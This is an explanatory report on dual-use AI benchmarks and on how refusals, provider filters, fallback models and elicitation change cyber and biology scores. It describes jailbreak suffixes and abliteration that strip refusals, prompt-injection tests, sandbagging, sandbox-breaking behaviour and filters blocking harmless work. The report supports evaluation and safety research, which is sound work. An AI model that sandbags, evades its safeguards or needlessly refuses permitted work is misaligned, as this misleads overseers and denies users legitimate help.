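# Dual-use AI benchmarks: when a high score is good for one reader and bad for another

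## What a dual-use benchmark measures and why readers disagree about the score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Developers and outside testers run an AI model through the tasks and publish the result, usually as the percentage completed, so that others can compare models. A dual-use benchmark tests a skill that people can use both to protect and to harm. Most examples come from computer security and biology. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing the program and attacking it, and a scientist who grows viruses for vaccine research knows things that would help someone who wanted to spread them. Nearly every reader hopes scores on an ordinary benchmark will rise, but on a dual-use benchmark a hospital's security team may want a high score while an official who worries about cyberattacks wants a low one.

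Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, met this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. One of its tests was CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from known flaws in real open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it, and the score is the share of tasks it solves on the first try. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, explains that in the version most developers report, the model also gets the source code from before the repair. It proves its answer by submitting an input that triggers the flaw.

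Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the test report for the next model. Opus 4.6, the previous model, scored 73.8%, according to Anthropic's release announcement for Opus 4.7. The gap of 0.7 percentage points is about eleven of the 1,507 tasks. If each task is an independent trial, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gap is well within chance. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected technology and security companies, scored 83.1%.

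No progress would normally be a disappointment for a new flagship model. But Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to weaken the model's cyber skills while leaving its other skills alone. The press read the release both ways. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, treated the distance from Mythos Preview as a concession, as a customer would. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, wrote that the company "deliberately throttles" cyber capabilities, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording.

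It is hard to tell whether the experiment worked. The Decoder reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, rose from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 64.3% for Opus 4.7. CyberGym results stayed flat, which could mean that the reduction succeeded or that the new training did little for this kind of task. To tell which explanation is right, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment, and its announcement describes no such comparison.

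### What goes into a score

A score like 73.1% depends on several things, including the model's ability and its willingness. Ability is how well the model performs a task when it tries, and willingness is how often it tries instead of refusing. Developers train their models to decline some requests, and when the model itself declines, this is called a model refusal. A capable model that often refuses can therefore score badly.

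The company that runs a model can add safeguards to it. Anthropic's cyber safeguards are classifiers, which are separate filters that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier stops a request or an answer, that is a provider block, and it can happen even if the model would have complied. The safeguards-off score comes from a run with the provider's filters off, though the model still has its training to refuse. The deployed score comes from the product as users get it, with all safeguards on. For Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, Anthropic reports 73.1% with the filters off and 7.1% with them on. Two readers who each saw a different one of these figures could reach opposite conclusions about the model.

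Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. Anthropic first reported a CyberGym score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised it to 73.8% without changing the model. It had changed the settings of its harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and runs its commands, "to better elicit cyber capability". Opus 4.7's score was 6.5 points higher than the first figure but roughly equal to the second.

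The Chinese company Tencent (2026) found an even larger effect. It ran GLM-5.1, a model from Zhipu AI, inside its own security system, in which several agents divide up the work, and solved 1,265 of 1,506 CyberGym tasks, or 84.0%. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, a general programming tool. A low score from a weak setup is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless. Tencent's figure is also slightly above Mythos Preview's, but this is little evidence of which model is stronger, since the two ran in different systems.

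Even a well-elicited score covers only the tasks in the test. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by ten points. Anthropic also gave both models a set of crashes in an older version of Firefox and had them write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. Anthropic ran this test without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. A regulator who looked only at CyberGym would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

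Part of the problem is that strong models score near the maximum on older tests. The research group Epoch AI notes that this was true of many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid a large gap in the models' ability to develop exploits. Newer tests leave more room for improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Benchmarks have a further limit for defenders because, as depthfirst points out, reproducing a known flaw is only one part of what security teams do.

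### WMDP, a test that its makers want models to fail

A benchmark's desirable direction is whether a given reader prefers a higher or lower score. CyberGym has no official desirable direction, but the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) does. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure hazardous knowledge and to test ways of removing that knowledge from models. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement gives 4,157, the count in the first release.) Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

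Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and the team removed them.

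The P in WMDP stands for proxy, so Li and colleagues checked how well the public questions represent more dangerous knowledge. They had removed 122 biology questions from the public set because the questions contained sensitive information, and they used these as a private test. A small open model, Zephyr-7B, scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team removed knowledge from the model. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair stand-in for more dangerous facts in biology. The check did not cover cybersecurity or chemistry, and because it compared one set of questions with another, it cannot show that a high scorer could help anyone carry out an attack. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable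 to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

The removal of knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. The method in the paper, RMU, continues the model's training with a loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) in two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first part disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, by pushing that activity towards a random direction. The second part penalises any change in its activity on ordinary text, for which the authors used Wikipedia articles, and α sets the balance between the two. To see what else the model had lost, they also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. These are their results for Yi-34B, a larger open model:

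| Test | Direction the authors count as good | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Lower | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Lower | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | Higher | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| MMLU college biology | Higher | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | Higher | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU computer security | Higher | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The raw percentages understate the drop, because correct guesses add more to the lower scores. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its score is k + 0.25(1 − k). By that formula, the share of WMDP biology questions that Yi-34B could answer without guessing fell from about 67% to about 8%.

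For the purpose of the paper, this is a success. A virologist would look at the fifth row, where the score on an introductory virology test has fallen to roughly the level of guessing. Li and colleagues want a low score on WMDP's 228 dual-use virology questions and count a high score on MMLU virology as good, but the unlearning lowered both. Another 228 WMDP questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits of that research. A correct answer to one of these questions is evidence of both hazardous knowledge and ordinary scientific competence. They list the loss of virology and computer security knowledge as a shortcoming, and warn that unlearning dual-use knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers".

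Their experiments also show why it matters whether a model scores low because it is unable or unwilling to answer. The original Yi-34B refused two hazardous requests, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. An automated attack, which adds a string of odd text to the prompt and keeps adjusting it, got past both refusals in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps of the same attack. Two prompts are thin evidence, but the results fit the idea that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and unlearning goes further. However, when they retrained another unlearned model on cybersecurity texts, its WMDP score recovered. An attacker who can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can do the same.

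### Who reads the score, and what they decide

People want different scores mainly because they have different decisions to make.

| Reader | What the reader decides | Desirable direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, such as a company's security team | Whether to use the model to find and repair flaws | Higher |
| Working scientist | Whether to rely on the model for research questions | Higher |
| Regulator judging misuse | Whether the public may have the model, and with what restrictions | Lower |
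| Customer | Which model to buy for general work | Usually higher, as a sign of overall skill |
| Developer | Whom to give the model to, and which safeguards to add | Higher for approved users, lower for the public |

These preferences depend on who will use the model. A security team wants a high score from its own tools and a low one from its attackers' tools, but if a model is open to everyone, both sides can use it. To address this, Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which the developer serves a weakened model to the general public and the full one to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.7, but used filters instead of the unlearning that Li and colleagues had proposed. It blocked high-risk cyber requests by default and invited security professionals to apply to a Cyber Verification Program. A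 model released this way needs at least two scores, because the public and approved users get different versions.

All these readers need the score to be right, even though they disagree about whether a high score is good. Suppose a security team is deciding whether to adopt a model, a regulator is deciding whether to allow or restrict its general release, and each acts on the published score. Using invented numbers, say the team gains 10 units if it adopts a high-ability model and loses 4, in wasted time, if it adopts a low-ability one. The regulator counts general release as a loss of 30 if the model has high ability and a gain of 5 if it has low ability. Declining to adopt and restricting release both count as 0.

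| True ability | Published score | Security team | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Adopts: +10 | Restricts: 0 |
| Low | Low | Declines: 0 | Allows: +5 |
| High | Low (wrong) | Declines: 0, when it could have had +10 | Allows: −30, when it could have had 0 |
| Low | High (wrong) | Adopts: −4, when it could have had 0 | Restricts: 0, when it could have had +5 |

A high score makes the team more likely to use the model and the regulator less likely to let everyone use it. But in both rows where the score is wrong, both do worse than they would with a correct one. Even if the regulator hopes a model is weak, a test that makes a strong model look weak doesn't help the regulator. With these numbers, the regulator's worst error by far is underrating a model, so it has the most reason to insist on thorough elicitation.

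The table simplifies by giving both readers the same "true ability". In practice, a security team without special access cares about the deployed score, which reflects what the product will do for it. A regulator also has to consider what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals and filters.

### Attempt rate and conditional accuracy

A little arithmetic separates some of these quantities. Suppose a test has N items, the model tries T of them and gets R right, and the testers count every refusal as a failure. The score is R/N, and

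R/N = (T/N) × (R/T)

T/N is the attempt rate, the share of items the model tries. R/T is the conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers among the items it tried. So the score is the attempt rate multiplied by the conditional accuracy, and many different pairs of numbers give the same product. Here are two imaginary models on a test of 100 items:

| | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
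|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 40% | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% |

Both models score 40%, so they tie on a leaderboard. A security team would soon notice the difference, because Model A gives it 60 wrong answers to check, while Model B gives it only 10, along with 50 refusals. The difference is more serious for a regulator. Model A attempted every item, so 40% is its ability on this test, at least with this amount of elicitation. Model B's ability on the whole test could be anywhere from 40%, if it would have failed every item it refused, to 90%, if it would have solved them all. If it did as well on the refused items as on the others, it would reach 80%, so someone who found a way past its refusals might have a model that solves twice as many items as the published score suggests.

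The same arithmetic gives only a rough estimate of how many tasks got through when the filters were on for Opus 4.7. If we count a blocked task as one the model did not try, and assume the filters blocked easy and hard tasks at the same rate, a fall from 73.1% to 7.1% means that about one task in ten got through. If the tasks that got through were easier than average, the share was smaller, but still at least 7.1%.

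WMDP largely avoids the problem through its scoring method. For open models, Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most probable as its answer. The model cannot decline, so the attempt rate is always 100%. If testers instead let a model write its reply and counted refusals as failures, a model that refused half the questions and guessed the rest would average 12.5%. A score well below 25% on a four-option test is therefore a sign of something other than ignorance, possibly refusal, a marking fault or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

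### Tests on which readers agree

For many safety tests, readers agree on whether a high score is good. In the same *System Card* that has the CyberGym results, Anthropic reports how its models respond to requests that are harmful or clearly break its rules, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the share of responses that do not help with the harm, and Opus 4.7 reached 97.43% without any added instructions. Anthropic notes under the table that "higher numbers are better". A security team, a biologist and a regulator could all accept that, because none of them has a legitimate need for that help. The charts for CyberGym have no such note. The harmful requests mainly test a model's willingness to help, while CyberGym is meant to test its ability.

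Among the harmful requests, Opus 4.7 did worst on those about illegal drugs. Some of its answers gave safety advice to people who were going to take the drugs anyway, and Anthropic says the line between reducing harm and enabling it is particularly hard to draw here.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups. It blocks work on computer worms, which almost never has a harmless purpose. It also blocks writing exploits by default, but it expects some of that work to be legitimate and lets practitioners apply for an exemption. It allows searching for vulnerabilities by default because harmless uses are common. Readers would mostly agree that a model should refuse to work on worms, but they disagree about scores for the other two groups.

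## How refusals and safeguards change a score

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's system card. Fable 5 has extra filters that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and for work on building frontier AI systems. Any difference between the two scores on the same test setup therefore comes from the safeguards or from chance.

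Mythos 5 and Fable 5 score almost the same on ordinary programming tests, with 80.3% and 80% respectively on SWE-bench Pro. On tests of hacking skill, the filters trigger so often that Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5.

### One task through four layers

ExploitBench is a hacking test that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to write an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 points, called "flags", for progress ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. A run lasts up to 300 exchanges between the model and the test software.

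A model refusal is the first thing that can stop one of these tasks. Refusals seem to be rare on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 managed to run its own code on more than half of the flaws, so it must have tried at least that many.

The provider's filters work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On long tasks, the filters can let the model work for a while and then stop it partway. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, oversimplifies these cases by describing the filters as checking each prompt before it reaches Fable 5.

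The result of a blocked request depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's strongest public model, answers instead, and the app tells the user. In the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, a blocked request fails by default and the software gets a reason for the refusal, though a developer can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. The same ExploitBench task can therefore end with a weaker model's attempt or with no answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, most outside evaluators used the API. Those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search its logs to find out which model had done the work.

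The filters that apply depend on the user's access level. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, use Mythos 5, so the filters that would stop a Fable 5 user do not apply to them.

| Type of score | Training to refuse | Provider's filters | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | On | On | On in the apps, off by default in the API | Fable 5 |
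| Safeguards-off | On | Off | None | Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cyber tests |
| Helpful-only | Removed | Off | None | The version of Mythos 5 in some biology tests |

For the ExploitBench results in the middle row, Anthropic ran the ordinary Mythos 5, which still has its training to refuse. Anthropic's description of the runs as "with all safeguards turned off" is therefore easy to misread.

The layers can also work against each other. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next versions of the pair. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks came out slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the filter sent some requests to fallback models, which answered them when Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

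### Tests on which the filters stop nearly every run

Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points on ExploitBench when it made one uninterrupted attempt, and 10.75 when the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of the 410 runs (41 flaws, with five runs of each in both settings), after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. If so, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is the performance the public loses because of the filters. All the figures below were measured with safeguards off, and the ExploitBench row uses the setting with reminders to keep going.

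| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox, share of trials with a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym, share of known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The two models, like Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, are much closer on CyberGym than on the Firefox test. The fallback would therefore lower a user's CyberGym score by less than six points but remove nine-tenths of the working exploits on Firefox, so a regulator can't judge from any single test how much protection the filters give.

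Treating Fable 5 as Opus 4.8 is also an estimate, and it could be too low or too high. If Fable 5 makes progress in its first 27 or so turns, Opus 4.8 would continue from there, and the result could be higher than 5.56. But ordinary users of Opus 4.8 probably face filters too. Anthropic recommends that people doing dual-use security work use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which would be unnecessary if everyone had full access. Someone outside the programme might get much less than 5.56, just as Opus 4.7 scored much lower on CyberGym with its filters on.

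ProgramBench caused more confusion. In each of its 200 tasks, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It can't use the internet or tools that turn compiled programs back into code. Anthropic left out 34 tasks where even the original program did not reliably pass the tests. On the other 166, Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. Each range covers runs of one to five working sessions.

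The June card gives no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench. Anthropic says this is because its cyber filters block rebuilding a compiled program, since attackers study compiled programs when they have no source code. But none of the ProgramBench tasks involve attacking anything.

Outside reports agree that the filters stopped every task. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the model refused all 200 tasks, scored zero and still topped the benchmark's ranking, but does not explain how. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* lists ProgramBench with a fallback rate of 100%, which likely explains the result. If Opus 4.8 answered every task, the ranking could have credited its work to Fable 5. Machine Heart's text is a condensed republication, so the ranking is less certain than the refusals.

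By September, Fable 5 had a ProgramBench score. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 86.3% for Fable 5, 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5, a newer public model. Anthropic does not report how often the filters activated during these runs. The 86.3% lies within the June ranges for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so the score alone does not show which model completed the tasks.

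Anthropic does give fallback rates for a related experiment, in which teams of Fable 5.1 agents worked on the same tasks with the filters on. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns. A reader who saw only the 72% would think Opus 5 had done most of the work, but the lower figure alone could also mislead, because one replaced turn can matter if it comes at a critical step. Anthropic advises using these results to compare team arrangements, not as absolute measures of performance.

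### Terminal-Bench, where one run in five fell back

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a more typical case. Its 89 tasks involve practical programming through a text command line, and Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials per model. In 20.9% of trials (about 93), a filter stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
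| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If filters picked trials at random, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does on the whole test, Fable 5's score would be a simple mixture:

0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower, a difference of about 11 or 12 trials. One possible explanation is that the filters tended to stop tasks on which Opus 4.8 falls further behind Mythos 5 than usual. If the stopped tasks were equally hard for both models, replacing one model with the other would lower the score no more than usual.

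Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. If the whole gap came from the 20.9% of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 scored 3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7 points lower on those trials than Mythos 5 would have. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by 5.3 points on the whole test, so it would have to trail by about 2 points on the other trials. This is plausible, since the filters target specialised technical work, where a stronger model may have its biggest lead.

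Switching models mid-task could also lower the score. Opus 4.8 takes over another model's files and plan, and it may misread them or need time to start again. To explain the whole gap, Opus 4.8 would have to score about 12 points lower on tasks it takes over than on tasks it starts itself. The switch could also raise the score if Fable 5 had already done the hard part.

Chance could explain the gap as well. If each trial is independent, Fable 5's score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The predicted 86.9% has a smaller standard error, about 1.3 points, because it is based on two measured scores. The difference between them then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the gap is only 2.6 points. The true standard error is probably a little smaller, because all three models did the same tasks, but the gap is still weak evidence that anything needs explaining. Anthropic could distinguish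 between the three explanations by publishing Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's scores on just the tasks that the filters stopped.

In September Anthropic reported a larger gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of 66 tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, each with a standard error of up to two points. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

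The tasks cover areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, mechanical design, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. paddo points out that none of these is cybersecurity and concludes that the filters lowered the score by five points by interfering with work they were never meant to affect. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the filters as imprecise. paddo also says that graphics-chip code and proof software triggered the filters, but this is a guess, because the footnote does not list the tasks.

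Benchmarks like these probably overstate how often ordinary users encounter the filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Sessions aren't directly comparable to benchmark trials, and a long technical trial has more chances to trigger the filters. Still, Mythos 5's score is a good guide for most people who use Fable 5, though a poor one for anyone who works in security or biology.

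### Scoring a task that the filters stopped

Testers commonly count a blocked task as a failure, accept the fallback model's answer, leave the task out, or publish two scores. The choice affects the result on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic accepted the fallback answers and got 84.3%. Leaving out the blocked trials would have given an estimated 88%, the score we assume Fable 5 got on the trials it finished alone.

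| Treatment of blocked tasks | Fable 5's score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 70% | The product without a fallback |
| Accept the fallback answer | 84.3% | The product with a fallback |
| Leave out | About 88% | Fable 5 on the tasks its filters allow |

Without the 88% assumption, the published numbers still put the first figure between 63% and 79%. GPT-5.5 got 83.4% on this test with OpenAI's own tool, so the same trials could give a score below GPT-5.5's or well above it.

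Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, accepted the fallback answers in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. It also reports that Fable 5 came first with 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. Accepting the fallback answers is reasonable for a customer who will use Fable 5 with the fallback on.

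Counting the fallback answers as failures could have reversed the order. If those answers were about as good as the rest, this would have removed about 5 points and left Fable 5 near 60, below Opus 4.8's score of about 62 or 63. This estimate is rough because it treats every task in the index as having the same weight. A customer who used the API with no fallback might then have found the older model more useful, at least on this mix of tasks.

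Vals AI, another testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on its own index: 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. The scores are close because few of the index's tasks trigger the filters. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the choice between these two scoring methods changed the result by almost 38 points. Publishing both scores makes more work for readers, but it lets them choose the one that matches how they will use the model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, also separated the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those on which Opus 4.8 helped.

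ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions, which would lose their value if they leaked. It offered to post results if it could test without that condition. The missing score is therefore not a sign that the model is weak or heavily filtered.

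Comparisons become unreliable when testers mix these methods, and Anthropic mixes them in its September card. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 got zero for any task that the filters stopped. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 got zero for such tasks, while Fable 5.1 got credit for the fallback model's answer. The reported rise on AutomationBench, from 17.1 to 31.4, therefore comes partly from the change in scoring, and Anthropic does not say how much. On OfficeQA, a test of questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with its filters on (80.2%) with Mythos 5 with its filters off (79.0%).

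The choice also matters in safety tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to paddo, 64% of the requests in one of these tests fell back to another model, and every successful attack was on one of those fallback answers rather than on the 2,826 answers that came from Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had left out the fallback answers, it would have reported a perfect result that users of the product couldn't rely on.

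paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. These numbers support that only partly. The filters send the most suspicious requests to the fallback model, so it may have faced the strongest attacks. To find out how much weaker it is, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on both models with the filters off.

### When the filters change after release

A safeguards-off score stays valid as long as the weights and the test setup stay the same, but a deployed score can change whenever the company adjusts its filters. When Fable 5 became available again in July 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent. paddo reports that the outside tester BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model was the same, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

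Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026). It knew this would stop many harmless questions, but a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter blocks, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then used these rules to produce new training examples and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

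The fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5. An invented example shows how the two changes could affect a score. Suppose Fable 5 answers 90% of the questions on a biology test correctly, Opus 5 80% and Opus 4.8 70%. In June the filters block every question. In August they block 15% of a general biology test, in line with the 85% reduction, and still block all of a virology test.

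| Test and scoring method | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| General biology, fallback answers accepted | 70% | 88.5% |
| General biology, blocked questions count as failures | 0% | 76.5% |
| Virology, fallback answers accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Virology, blocked questions count as failures | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5's weights are the same in every cell. A teacher would see a much better product in the first two rows, while a virologist would see no change in the last. The rise from 0% to 76.5% came from letting through ordinary biology while keeping dual-use topics blocked, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as a gain in dangerous ability. The effect on any particular test could be larger or smaller, since Anthropic measured the 85% on its products and not on a benchmark.

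Other filters have changed as well. Mowshowitz records in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, within days of the June launch, Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard on AI-development requests with a visible fallback. In September it let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had blocked. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The deployed score on a benchmark that supplies source code could therefore jump even if the model itself had not improved.

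Anthropic kept the two-name arrangement in its November release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes about Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. That is a sensible way to discuss the model's ability, but people who plan to use the public version need to check whether a score is for Fable or Mythos.

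*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally strong. If Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 on a technical test, some of the gain may come from fewer blocked requests. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1, both with their filters off, would show how much of the gain comes from the model itself.

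## Testing a version of the model that does not refuse

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it ran a near-final version on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test of a copy trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology. That copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

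A refusal-ablated run tests a model after its tendency to refuse has been removed, to estimate its ability without refusals lowering the score. With the attempt rate close to 100%, the score nearly equals the conditional accuracy. In a safeguards-off run, the model can still refuse, so refusals can still lower the score.

Scores from deployed models are no substitute for testing a version that does not refuse, because filtering varies so much between products. *FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models on dangerous chemical, biological and cyber tasks and found that the rate of silent filtering by providers ranged from zero to 78.6%.

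Testers get a model that doesn't refuse in several ways, and the resulting scores answer different questions.

| Version | Who makes it | What changes | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | The developer | The training to refuse is absent or reversed | What can this model do when it tries? |
| Worst-case training | Usually the developer of an open model | Refusals go, and further training adds skill in a dangerous field | What could a skilled attacker turn this model into? |
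| Abliterated release | Outsiders who download open weights | An edit to the weights suppresses refusals | What can this altered copy do? |

Abliteration relies on a finding that refusals in many open chat models depend on a small, identifiable part of the model's internal activity. Editing the weights can suppress that part without retraining. The "abliterated" label on a download is only the publisher's description, and the publisher may have made other changes too.

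### A test where refusals hid the ability

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of what removing refusals can reveal. The researchers gave models safe Python programs and asked them to add an SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Their purpose was defensive, since people who build flaw detectors need many examples of vulnerable code. They used the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and abliterated each one themselves. Each model tried 20 longer web applications and 50 short programs, three times each.

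| Model size | Programs | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion | Short | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

Removing refusals revealed ability that was already there but didn't create any. Before the edit, the largest of the three models looked the least capable. Afterwards, it succeeded on about nine in ten programs or more. The smallest model had hardly refused anything, so it had nothing to gain, and its scores dropped only slightly, within the variation between runs. When the smallest model failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

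The 7-billion model's results also test this report's earlier assumption that a model would do as well on the items it refused as on the items it tried. On the longer programs, it refused 44 of 60 requests and succeeded on 13 of the 16 it tried, a conditional accuracy of 81%. After the edit, it succeeded on 54 of 60, or 90%. The assumption would have given a good estimate here, since the 9-point difference is within the standard error of about ten points for a figure based on 16 attempts. It gives no estimate for the 14-billion model, which tried nothing, so estimating that model's accuracy requires a version that doesn't refuse.

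Carleo and colleagues studied one kind of flaw in one programming language and one family of models. They also had more control than most testers because they made the edits themselves and rejected any altered model whose ordinary writing got noticeably worse. At least 93% of the code from the models they kept was valid Python.

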